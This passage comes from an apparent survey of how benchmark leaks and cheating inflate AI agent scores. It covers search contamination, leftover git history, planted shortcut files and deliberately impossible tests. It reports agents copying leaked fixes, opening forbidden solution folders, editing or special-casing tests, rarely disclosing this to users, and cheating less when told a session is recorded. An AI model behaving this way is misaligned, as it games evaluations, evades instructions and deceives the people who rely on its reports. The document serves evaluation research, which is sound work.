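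Half a point also doesn't measure all search-time contamination, because papers, blogs and mirror sites may carry the same questions. No condition blocked every known copy while leaving the rest of the web open, so the experiment cannot show how often the agent used another copy when one was blocked.

### Grades of leakage and the 4% figure

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tried to improve on the detector. They pointed out that finding a benchmark's page is different from finding an answer, and distinguished three grades of leakage:

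- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that suggests benchmark material, such as one containing the benchmark's name.
- **Question-context leakage:** a page the agent opens contains the question's wording, or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** a page contains both the question and the correct answer.

They detected the first grade by matching addresses against a list of patterns, the second by measuring how much of the question's text appeared on the page, and the third by having a language model judge the page. When people checked the judge's decisions, it had found 83% of the explicit leaks on part of one benchmark, with no false positives. On another benchmark, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real. The address patterns are much less selective. They include all of GitHub and common words such as "test" and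 "question", so an ordinary page about a blood test could count as benchmark metadata.

Most of the experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose full transcripts the researchers could inspect. It answered questions from six medical benchmarks with search on and off. The researchers then split the search-on results by whether the agent's searches had returned benchmark metadata.

| Benchmark | Questions | Search off | Search on | Metadata found | No metadata found | Search on minus no metadata |
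|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.00% | 91.28% | 88.03% | 92.78% | −1.50 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.47% | 87.34% | 86.12% | 90.24% | −2.90 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 91.96% | 94.86% | 95.68% | 94.24% | +0.62 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.45% | 40.61% | 44.97% | 37.64% | +2.97 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 15.44% | 24.83% | 29.17% | 20.78% | +4.05 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.15% | 76.17% | 80.00% | 74.38% | +1.79 |

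The paper's headline claim is that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%, a figure it attributes to HLE-149, a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The paper gives no calculation, but the figure matches the last column, where the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.83%) is 4.05 points above its score on the 77 questions for which the agent found no metadata (20.78%). If that is the source, the 4% is a difference between scores on different sets of questions, not the measured effect of removing a leak. Han and colleagues needed a block to correct this kind of comparison.

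Wang and colleagues state that such comparisons assume the subsets are about equally hard, so the gap in scores is mainly due to contamination. Their MedQA results count against this assumption, because the agent scored 88.03% when it found metadata and 92.78% when it did not. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, finding benchmark material would have lowered the agent's score by almost 5 points. It seems more likely that hard questions lead to longer searches, which have more chances of turning up a flagged address.

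The MedQA gap is also stronger evidence than the HLE-149 gap. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as MedQA's about one time in a hundred. On HLE-149, the agent answered 21 of 72 questions correctly with metadata and 16 of 77 without, a gap that chance would produce almost one time in four.

The finer grades of leakage better show how much copying could have contributed to the HLE-149 score. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions and got all three right, so those answers added at most 2 points to its score. For three other questions, it found the wording without the answer and got all of them wrong. The remaining 18 successes in the metadata group came from questions where the detectors found neither the wording nor the answer. The detectors may have missed some leaks, but these results give little support for an inflation of 4%.

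The figure is not a safe upper limit for the other benchmarks either. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found explicit answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions and got about 95% of these right. If it would have scored the same on these questions without search as it did on the rest of the benchmark (72.47%), the answers added about 5 points to its overall score. But the subtraction that gives 4.05 for HLE-149 gives −2.90 for MedMCQA, which would mean that contamination lowered the score on the benchmark where answers leaked most. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that finding metadata is not enough to show that an agent benefited.

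They also looked at the agent's provisional answers within each run. On MedQA, 8% were correct just before an explicit answer appeared and 90% just after. This jump is good evidence that the agent used what it found. In one run, it found the answer on the homework site Chegg and dropped its own line of reasoning. The jump is much weaker evidence that the agent needed the leaked answers, because the researchers counted a turn with no provisional answer as wrong. The agent scored 89% on MedQA with search switched off, so many of those runs would probably have ended correctly without the leak.

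### Date cutoffs

A date cutoff should remove every copy of a benchmark posted after it, including copies on sites the evaluator doesn't know about. But Perplexity filters by the date it has recorded for each page, and Han and colleagues warn that pages without a date may get through.

Forecasting researchers often test models on questions about past events and use a date filter on search to hide the outcome, but these filters can fail badly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked about 390 such questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They retrieved around 100 pages per question on Google and somewhat fewer on DuckDuckGo, then had a language model look for information from after the cutoff. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page directly revealed the answer.

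Some pages keep their original date even when their owners update them. Others are old but display new material alongside the original text. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on the page doesn't solve the problem, because that date can also be wrong. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023.

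Date filters on commercial search services for AI agents also let answers through. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested 60 settled questions and found that a date filter reduced the share with a revealed answer from 87% to 60% on Tavily and from 73% to 43% on Serper. On Exa, the share was 90% without the filter and 92% with it. With search results saved while the questions were still open, the share was 10%, and most of those cases were false alarms or facts already public at the time. Saved results are therefore a much more reliable way to control what an agent can know, but someone has to collect them in advance.

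The date-cutoff scores from Han and colleagues could thus be too high or too low as a measure of honest research. Late pages that slipped through the filter would inflate the scores, but a working filter would also lower them by removing legitimate sources that appeared after the benchmark's release, such as new research on a question's subject. A cutoff also does not remove older pages from which the designers took questions.

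### Blocklists in published scores

Developers now commonly use blocklists when they report scores for agents that search. For Humanity's Last Exam, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) used a blocklist that included Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes one for BrowseComp. Neither gives a score without the blocklist, so readers can't tell how much it changed the results.

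Blocklists also complicate comparisons over time. OpenAI reports 82.7% on BrowseComp for GPT-5.4 and 65.8% for GPT-5.2, but it tested the newer model later and with a longer blocklist. It says the scores also reflect changes in its search system and in the internet. If the longer list had any effect, it probably made the test harder for GPT-5.4, but the other changes could have raised or lowered its score. Publishing the blocklist at least lets others repeat the test, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes the blocklists Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp.

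A developer can also correct a score without a rerun. Anthropic (2026) revised its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%, after better detection flagged three more cases of cheating. Three questions out of 2,500 is 0.12%, so the change is consistent with counting all three as failures. That is a reasonable penalty for using a leak, but it assumes that the model would have failed without the leak. In the *Glasseek* experiment, that assumption would have been wrong for most of Apodex-mini's leaked successes and about half of Agents-A1's.

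### Why switching off search does not answer the question

Turning off search blocks the agent's access to every online copy of a benchmark, including copies the evaluator doesn't know about. It also blocks access to all legitimate online sources. The resulting drop in score reflects both losses, and comparing the scores with and without search doesn't show how much each contributed.

Search raised Tongyi DeepResearch's score by similar amounts on MedMCQA (14.9 points) and MedXpertQA (12.2 points), but the agent may have succeeded in different ways. Wang and colleagues found explicit answers in about 24% of its MedMCQA runs and under 1% of its MedXpertQA runs. Copying could account for the whole gain on MedMCQA but at most about 1 point of the gain on MedXpertQA, unless the detector missed many leaks.

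In other cases the benefit of search may come entirely from leaks, meaning pages that give away the outcome. El Lahib and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of retrieved pages for 93 forecasting questions and compared its Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the outcome or revealed it. The researchers could see where the benefit came from only because they removed the leaking pages and kept the others. They had chosen questions for which search had turned up the answer, so the result may not hold for forecasting in general.

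A small gap between the scores with and without search is no evidence of honest work either. Wang and colleagues also ran Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions, and it scored 99% with search and 97% without. If the agent behaved consistently from run to run, the bounds from the previous section imply that it needed search for only two or three of its successes. Yet on 60 of the questions, it visited a page containing both the question and its answer.

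Blocking particular sites is more informative because most honest sources stay available. If accuracy falls on the questions where an agent had found a leak, the size of the fall estimates how many of those successes needed the blocked pages while the rest of the web was open. The evaluator should also check the clean questions, because Hugging Face and GitHub host documentation and research as well as benchmark copies. A block that hinders honest research should lower scores on clean questions too. For Agents-A1, the 45-point fall on 11.2% of runs accounts for almost all of the 5.1-point overall loss. This fits a block that did no harm elsewhere, but the numbers would be the same if Pang and colleagues had rerun only the leaked questions.

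Blocking sites works less well when the page that leaks the answer is also a legitimate source. Valyu, a search agent that draws on curated sources such as the medical research database PubMed, visited no pages with leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. On 100 PubMedQA questions, Wang and colleagues found leaks in either 65 or 78 cases (their paper gives both figures). PubMedQA takes its questions from PubMed abstracts, so an agent that looks up the relevant study, as a doctor reasonably would, also finds the answer key. Blocking PubMed would remove the study along with the answer key.

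## Experiments that remove files, tools and permissions

An evaluator usually controls every file in the agent's environment, and deleting the right one can close a leak without affecting honest work. On the web, an evaluator cannot remove PubMed's answers and leave its studies in place. Tools and permissions are also harder to remove cleanly than files, because an agent may use the same shell to run its tests and to look for a published fix.

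A fall in the score after an item is removed shows that the lost successes were illegitimate only if the item has no legitimate use, as with an answer key.

### Later versions of the code in SWE-bench

Each SWE-bench task comes with a copy of a project managed in Git, a program that stores every version of the code. Switching a copy back to the version before a fix changes the visible files, but the later versions can stay in Git's database. In 2025, users discovered that agents were searching SWE-bench's copies for the fixes. One agent, working on an old version of the testing tool pytest, found the bug already fixed in later versions and decided to apply the same fix.

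Members of the SWE-bench team discussed the leak on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and called it "a classic bug". They had written code to hide the later history and wrongly believed it was enough. They fixed the problem by releasing new containers, the packaged environments in which the agents run, without the relevant changes. The team had read many transcripts without noticing the leak, and said that only recent models seemed to exploit it.

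It is unclear how much the leak inflated scores. One team member wrote that it affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. Another user replied that the team had called its own search quick and preliminary, and had no automatic way to check old transcripts.

Later that year, SWE-bench (2025) published a comparison of submitted repairs with the official fixes, ignoring comments and any extra files the agent had changed. On Verified, an average of 6.7% of a submission's answers, about 34 of 500, contained the exact official fix. The highest rate was 13%, apart from one submission at 78.7%. That submission's file also included answers to 1,736 tasks outside Verified, and its rate on the 500 Verified tasks was 3.2%.

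These rates make wholesale copying unlikely, but they are a poor measure of the leak. When a fix is short, an honest agent can easily write the same lines as the maintainers, and the check misses a copied fix if the agent renames a variable. The average also includes submissions that predate the models that exploited the leak.

*Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of a code index for agents, explains that deleting branch names is not enough to remove later versions of the code, because anyone with a version's identifier can still open it until Git physically erases the data. Its researchers erased the data, checked that no later version could still be reached, and cancelled the 12 runs that failed the check. According to *Arctic-SWE*, the containers for SWE-bench Verified now come without later versions, but those for SWE-bench Pro still contain the fixes, so anyone who uses Pro has to remove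 them.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* reports the same leak in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. The paper's own preparation code had erased later versions from Python projects, but in the other projects it had only removed the link to the online original. Agents could find the fix using the number of a proposed change given in the task description.

The researchers repaired this and compared eight models' scores on the same 300 tasks, in the same harness, before and after. No model's score rose, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost the most, at 8 points, or 24 tasks. A loss as small as Qwen 3.6-flash's, about six tasks, could come from ordinary variation between runs. But if the repair had made no difference, at least one of the eight scores would probably have risen.

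These experiments do help show whether an agent's successes were legitimate. An agent asked to repair a bug has no legitimate use for versions of the project that already contain the repair. If removing those versions damaged nothing else, the lost points are successes that depended on the leak. Gupta and colleagues measured a similar leak in SWE-bench Pro but still report their main Pro scores for the original containers. This makes the scores easier to compare with other published results, but they are still inflated by the leak.

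### Replacing the history or trimming it

Evaluators can remove the leak by deleting only the history after the task's starting point, or by replacing the whole history with a single snapshot of the code. Cursor uses a snapshot while the agent works and restores the original history only for scoring.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), which examines tests of how well AI repairs security flaws, also uses a single snapshot by default. In a variant with the full history, an agent worked on a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug's description suggested a regression, meaning that something had stopped working after a change. The agent found the official fix with a single search of the history for the bug's number. The researchers note that for regressions, even an older change can contain the answer, and a snapshot removes those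 older changes as well.

Removing the history also prevents honest uses of it. When a Hacker News user asked why the benchmark kept any history, another replied that reading it is a valid way to solve certain bugs, and that real projects normally have it. *SWE-Time* (2026) contains tasks that require reading the history. The agent gets a report of a regression and a history that ends at a date chosen for that case, and has to trace the bug to the change that introduced it. Replacing the history with a snapshot would remove the evidence the agent needs and make the task impossible.

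Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes selective removal on a benchmark that the company Superconductor built from ten pieces of its own past work. Agents had produced 339 solutions under 38 combinations of model, harness and settings. In 49 of them, the agent had retrieved the original solution, and in 32 of those it had reused the code directly. Superconductor then deleted everything later than each task's starting point and blocked GitHub, which hosts its code. Agents kept the earlier history and could still compare and save their own changes.

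Superconductor excluded the contaminated solutions and reran the benchmark. The top-ranked agent, which used Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting, had seven contaminated solutions and fell to eighth place. Another agent, which used Cursor's model Composer 2.5, fell from eighth to sixteenth. Each agent had only about ten tasks, so some of the movement may be chance. Because the company blocked the history and GitHub at the same time, it's unclear how much each contributed. Blocking GitHub may also have deprived the agents of some legitimate help.

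Selective removal can miss leaks in the older history. *Code Isn't Memory* reports five runs in which an agent opened an earlier change to a file that the official fix also alters. It classifies these as leaks that could not be removed without changing the task. That classification may be too strict where the old change helps to explain the code but does not contain the fix, since reading a file's history is an ordinary part of debugging.

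Some evaluators leave the history in place and forbid the commands that read it, as in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*. If the researchers could not disable the commands in an agent's settings, they searched its transcript afterwards and counted any successful run that had used them as a failure. This treats every look at the history as if the agent had needed a leak to pass. In Superconductor's audit, all 339 runs used Git, most often to list past changes, but only 49 retrieved the solution, so a similar rule would have failed many runs that had not retrieved it.

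| Treatment of the history | Honest use that remains | Leak that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with one snapshot | The agent can compare its edits with the starting code | Copies of the fix outside the history |
| Delete only later versions | The agent can also study past changes and trace regressions | An earlier change that already contains the fix |
| Forbid commands that read it | The agent can still use Git for other purposes | The stored history, if another tool can read it |

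The best ablation would run the agent with the full history, the trimmed history and the snapshot. The drop in performance from the full to the trimmed history measures what the later versions contributed, and the further drop with the snapshot measures the value of the earlier history, which is mostly legitimate. Comparing only the full history with the snapshot gives the sum of the two. Cursor's comparison also cut off most network access, so the gap it found has at least three possible sources.

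### How many copies of an answer an environment can hold

Cleaning the history may still leave the answer elsewhere on the same machine. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts so that it learns to repeat what worked. Some of the training used CodeWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent adds features to existing software and earns a reward only if all the required tests pass.

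Agents discovered that they could recover the missing features from other copies of the software. On CodeWorld and FeatureBench, a similar benchmark, the copies were in:

- folders of files left over from building the software
- duplicate source directories
- packaged archives of the software
- the cache of a program that installs packages

On SWE-bench Verified, agents also retrieved fixes from the Git history. In one FeatureBench run, the agent took the code from a parallel source directory, then repaired the errors this caused. Blocking network access would not have removed any of these copies.

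In one early training run, agents recovered code in this way in 12.33% of all CodeWorld runs and in 42.84% of the runs that earned a reward. These two figures are enough to compare the success rates of runs with and without copying. If p is the share of all runs that earned a reward, then

Success rate with copying: 0.4284p / 0.1233 = 3.47p

Success rate without copying: 0.5716p / 0.8767 = 0.65p

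Runs that copied were therefore about 5.3 times as likely to succeed, whatever the value of p. This is strong evidence that agents often earned rewards by copying, but it does not show how many of those successes needed a copy. Agents may have copied more often on certain tasks, and some could have written the feature themselves.

Zhang and colleagues removed the leaked history, build files, installed copies and duplicate directories, but did not report scores before and after, so their cleanup was a repair rather than an ablation. An informative ablation would have compared an environment with all the copies to one with none, because an agent that lost one copy could have used another. That comparison would also have measured illegitimate success, since an agent has no legitimate use for a finished copy of the feature it is supposed to write.

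### Documentation and tools

Documentation is usually the opposite. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks involving the messaging service Slack, the file store Box, the project-management tool Linear and Google Calendar. An agent might have to create a calendar, find out when a colleague is free and schedule an event. It does this by writing code that calls each service's API, the interface other programs use to access the service.

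The researchers built replicas of the services so that every run could start from identical data. The harness compares the data before and after a run to check whether the right things changed. It ignores the sequence of calls, but it can detect unwanted side effects such as the deletion of an unrelated file. In an ablation, the researchers also varied the agents' access to API documentation to measure how much the documentation contributed to performance.

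API documentation explains how to make a request, but not which requests complete a particular task. In 66% of the tasks, the agent also has to query the service to discover identifiers, such as those of a user or file, which the documentation can't supply. If removing the documentation lowers the score, the drop measures how much it legitimately helped. A small drop would not show that agents ignore the documentation, because these are well-known public services and a model may remember their APIs from training. The model could then legitimately use its memory instead.

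Removing a tool may not remove a route if another tool gives access to the same things. A 2026 experiment tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, with their full set of tools, with only a command-line shell, and with only a tool that executes code. The tasks were invented computations and a small set of SWE-bench repairs, and the model, harness and prompts stayed the same.

Pass rates did not differ statistically significantly between the three sets for either agent on either type of task. The main differences were in cost. Using only the code tool was cheaper than the best alternative, or statistically tied with it, in three of the four combinations of agent and task type. In the fourth, Claude Code on SWE-bench, it cost 14.4% more, but that difference wasn't significant either.

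This is useful for choosing tools, but it doesn't show whether the agents succeeded legitimately. A program the agent writes can read files and start other programs, much as a shell can. If a leaked fix were on the machine, an agent could probably reach it with any of the three tool sets. Equal pass rates could therefore mean either no copying or the same amount of copying in every condition.

### Cryptography challenges at Delft

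*Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested three models on 15 challenges from the AICrypto benchmark at three levels of access. Each model attempted each challenge three times per level, for 405 runs in total. At the lowest level, the agent could only read the challenge files and reason about them. At the middle level, it could also run Python and use its standard library. At the highest, it could install any package, use command-line programs and access the internet.

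| Model | Read only | Run Python | Install packages and use the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.7% | 40.0% | 24.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.4% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 4.4% | 48.9% | 53.3% |
| All runs | 5.2% | 43.0% | 39.3% |
| Challenges solved at least once | 2 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

Being able to run Python raised successes from 7 of 135 runs to 58, because many of the challenges require exact arithmetic on very large numbers. Models cannot do this reliably by writing out the steps in words. The effect varied by type of challenge, from a gain of 100 points on the one challenge with a custom cipher to a loss of 6 points on classic ciphers.

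The effect of the widest access is much less certain. Successes fell from 58 to 53 overall, or 3.7 points. With wide access, Haiku had seven fewer successes and the Grok reasoning model had two more, out of 45 runs each. Iordache proposes from this that models need a certain level of reasoning ability before extra tools help them, but differences this small could easily be chance.

Iordache attributes the losses mainly to time spent choosing and installing software. Successful runs did take 20% longer with wide access, on the challenges that agents solved at both levels. But the time limit can't be the whole explanation, because fewer runs timed out with wide access in his figures, 68 instead of 75. Twelve of Haiku's runs with wide access also ended without a success, a crash or a timeout, while none did at the middle level.

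Although the average fell, successes on a challenge called BabyRSA 2019 rose from one of nine runs to eight of nine, because the models could use a ready-made function for finding prime numbers. Using a library function is legitimate for the same reason as looking up a factored number. The other 14 challenges must have lost 12 successes between them to produce the net loss of five.

The thesis therefore measures how access contributes to performance and has little bearing on cheating. The agents could also have used internet access to cheat, because people publish solutions to old challenges. Iordache's instructions prohibited looking for these solutions, and he found no requests to sites with published solutions in the logs of the 135 runs with internet access. The evidence that the agents succeeded honestly comes from this check of the logs rather than from the difference in scores.

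### Permissions

The three levels in the Delft experiment correspond roughly to permission to read, to execute code, and to use the network. Iordache set these limits through instructions to the model. He hid some capabilities from it and told it at every step what it was not allowed to do, because models tended to ignore a single instruction after five to ten steps. The experiment therefore tests what agents do when told not to use something, whereas an environment ablation removes the thing, so the result does not depend on whether the agent follows instructions.

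The highest level also combined several permissions. An agent could download a mathematics package, run a new command-line program or search for an explanation, and the total score does not separate their effects. A further condition could have the packages installed beforehand and the network closed. Comparing it with the other two would separate the effect of the packages from that of network access.

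Permission to change the tests is easier to classify, because in a repair task whose tests are fixed in advance, an agent has no legitimate reason to alter the tests that will grade it. Zhang and colleagues isolated the test files and restored the originals before scoring. This makes tampering useless without changing which commands the agent can run. If the score fell after this change, and the restored tests accept correct solutions, that would be good evidence that some earlier passes had depended on altered tests.

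Limits on time and memory also restrict what an agent can do. Gupta and colleagues ran models on Terminal-Bench with and without the benchmark's official limits. Removing the limits generally raised scores by 5 to 10%, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 73.9% to 83.1%. Scores obtained without the limits are not comparable with those obtained under the official rules. Extra time and memory do not reveal any answers, but the 9 points that Opus 4.6 gained from them slightly exceed the 8 points that Opus 4.7 lost in the *Claw-SWE-Bench* experiment when it could no longer read the published fixes.

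## Experiments that plant a shortcut or make the task impossible

When a score falls after an evaluator removes something, the evaluator still has to judge whether the lost successes were legitimate. Two other designs settle that question in advance, so their counts don't depend on a reviewer's reading of the transcripts. In one, the evaluator plants a shortcut, monitors it and counts the runs in which the agent takes it. In the other, the evaluator makes an honest pass impossible, so any agent that passes must have departed from the task.

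### Planted shortcuts

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted shortcuts in 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. They call an environment "hack-verifiable" if its designer has specified a set of shortcuts and a program can determine with certainty whether the agent took one. They represent each shortcut as a function h(observation, action) that equals 1 if the action uses the shortcut and 0 otherwise. In Wordle, for example, the agent could explore a small file system in which one file contained the secret word, and h equaled 1 when the agent opened that file.

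Models that ignored one kind of shortcut often took another. Among the 12 models tested, GPT-5.4 never opened a planted solution but exploited planted programming errors in 28% of its sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro took each of these shortcuts in fewer than 10% of its sessions, but it read a file containing its opponent's private instructions in 34.3% of its two-player game sessions.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They added a folder named "admin" to the agent's workspace, containing the task's reference solution and the tests that would grade the agent's work. A monitor recorded every access to these files as it happened.

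Five models attempted each task once under each of five prompt settings. One setting left the task text unchanged. The other four each added one instruction, which was a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, a warning about a possible information leak, a ban on opening solution or test files, or a ban on reading the admin folder. Of the 2,225 runs, 2,183 finished. The table shows the share of finished runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

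| Model | No warning | General warning | Leak warning | Solution and test files banned | Admin folder banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

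The general warning roughly halved the rate for every model except Gemini. Roth and colleagues consider a general warning the most realistic setting, because evaluators can tell agents not to cheat but can't name a leak they don't know about. Gemini's rate rose, but chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that the warning backfired. Each percentage comes from fewer than 90 runs, and the margin of error on a rate near one third is about 10 points either way. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 without a warning is well within that margin.

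Explicit bans worked much better, though not perfectly. In one run with the admin folder banned, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could not read the files but might be allowed to run them.

Agents also tended to open the planted files more often on harder tasks. The researchers measured this in the runs with the general warning. They graded difficulty by how long models took to solve each task legitimately, and counted tasks that no model solved as hard. Similarly, in the text games, agents used shortcuts more when Wordle allowed fewer guesses.

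### What the monitor counts

Roth and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the monitor covers only the planted files. If an agent exploits another weakness in the task, its run counts as clean. They chose version 2.1 of the benchmark partly to limit this problem, since its maintainers had revised 28 tasks after users reviewed them.

The lower bound assumes that every access to the planted files is illegitimate, and researchers disagree about that. In 222 of the 359 runs the monitor flagged, the agent accessed the solution, and in the other 137 it accessed only the tests. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) doesn't count reading the tests as cheating unless the agent edits them or writes its code around their expected answers. Counting only access to the solution would lower Gemini's rate in runs without a warning from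 47.7% to 20.9%, moving it from first to fourth among the five models. But this stricter count would miss some copying, because the test file for at least one task contained a complete reference solution.

It is also debatable whether the agents broke a rule. The researchers say that a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the text they publish contains no such instruction, only an explanation that the folder holds solutions and tests for validating the benchmark. An agent that copied the solution without being warned would still have cheated under CAISI's definition, which depends on the evaluator's intent, but it would not have broken an explicit rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the test file and offered to redo the work without it.

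The monitor records when an agent opens a file, but the agent may not use what it reads. It may open the file while exploring, or while searching its whole workspace for a keyword. In the text games, reading a planted solution consistently improved the agent's chances of winning, so agents evidently used what they found. The Terminal-Bench study does not report how much the folder raised pass rates. Running the same agents on the unmodified tasks would show how often the folder was enough to turn a failure into a pass.

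*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much an agent's result depended on a shortcut. It plants shortcuts in the data for three machine-learning tasks. In one task, the agent must predict a number for each record, and part of that number is a fixed amount shared by all records from the same source, such as a user. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up this amount instead of predicting it. A hidden second test contains only new sources. If a solution scores well on the public test and badly on the hidden test, it relied on the shortcut.

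Seven agents used the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and a warning reduced the rate by only 6.2 points. Unlike the Terminal-Bench figures, these rates come from model judges, which also saw the scores on both tests. On the two tasks that involved predicting numbers, the median increase in error on the second test was about 1.0 for runs the judges labelled as cheating and 0.01 for the rest.

### Making an honest pass impossible

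Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the task description. In "one-off" tasks, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the correct answer is 2. In "conflicting" tasks, two tests require different answers for the same input. The standard instructions tell the agent to follow the description, report faulty tests and leave the tests unchanged. An agent that does all this will fail, so the ideal score is zero.

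Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that neither the official fix nor the unfixed code could pass the altered tests.

This check missed a fault that *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later reported. In 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones, the alteration had broken the test file, sometimes so badly that it would not compile. Both the official fix and the unrepaired code fail with a broken test file, just as they do with a valid impossible test. But an agent usually can't get past a broken file without editing it, so these tasks probably lower the measured rates for models that cheat in other ways.

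GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or changed how the program compares values so that a wrong answer counted as equal to the expected one.

Agents cheated more on SWE-bench tasks whose original versions were easy, the reverse of the pattern with planted files. This is probably because an agent has to satisfy the contradictory test and all the others to pass an impossible task, so a weak agent may fail even if it is willing to cheat. A low cheating rate on ImpossibleBench is therefore poor evidence of honesty unless the model can solve the original tasks.

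### Hiding the tests or making them read-only

Zhong and colleagues also ran an environment ablation on the SWE-bench tasks. By default, agents could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible tasks almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored the scores on the original tasks and stopped agents from passing by editing tests. This worked best with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Agents could still write special cases, because that only requires reading the tests.

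Hiding the tests in an ordinary benchmark would combine honest and illegitimate losses in one drop in the pass rate, as switching off search does. Running the original and impossible versions together partly separates the two. A drop on the impossible tasks measures lost illegitimate passes, and a drop on the original tasks mostly measures lost honest ones.

The separation is incomplete because agents also cheat on solvable tasks. When Zhong and colleagues checked some of the runs on the original tasks that a model reviewer had flagged, most did involve cheating. Some of the score that agents lost when the researchers hid the tests may therefore have come from cheating. A smaller problem is that agents passed a few of the impossible tasks without seeing the tests. Most of these agents seem to have written unusually accommodating code to cope with tests they could not predict. Such code violates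 the task description but is hard to call deliberate cheating.

### Newer models and ambiguous instructions

Roth and colleagues (2026) also tested all the models from their Terminal-Bench experiment except Gemini on ImpossibleBench, and the four models exploited between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks. The same models cheated on at most 2% of the tasks in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark where the problems are solvable but agents can easily edit the tests or write the expected answers into their code. GLM-5.2 opened planted files more often than the other three models but exploited the fewest impossible tasks. So a model's rate on one of these benchmarks is a poor guide to its rate on another.

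Other 2026 experiments found much lower rates for some models. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the description. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 cheated in none of their 240 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested the Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench version of ImpossibleBench. Sonnet passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 2.8% and Haiku 1.7%.

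The wording of the instructions can greatly change these rates. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. Their loosest prompt asked the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. Ozer and Nti's instructions were similarly ambiguous because they said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. After Ozer and Nti added that the description takes priority over the tests, there was no cheating in 280 runs across seven models. Roth and colleagues do not say which prompt they used, so it is hard to know how much of their 78–100% rate is due to ambiguous instructions.

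Some passes on impossible tasks may therefore come from agents that made a reasonable guess about which instruction mattered more. But ambiguity can't explain everything. Ghosh reduced Sonnet 5.5's passes from 22 to 6 on the same 60 tasks by adding "This session is recorded." to its instructions, which gave no guidance on resolving the contradiction. In the 467 runs where Ozer and Nti's agents cheated, the model almost always recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but clearly explained it to the user in its report only 30% of the time. *why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, also describes models that ignored explicit instructions to undo unsuccessful work.

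### Whether a planted file resembles a real leak

An agent has to find a leak before it can use it:

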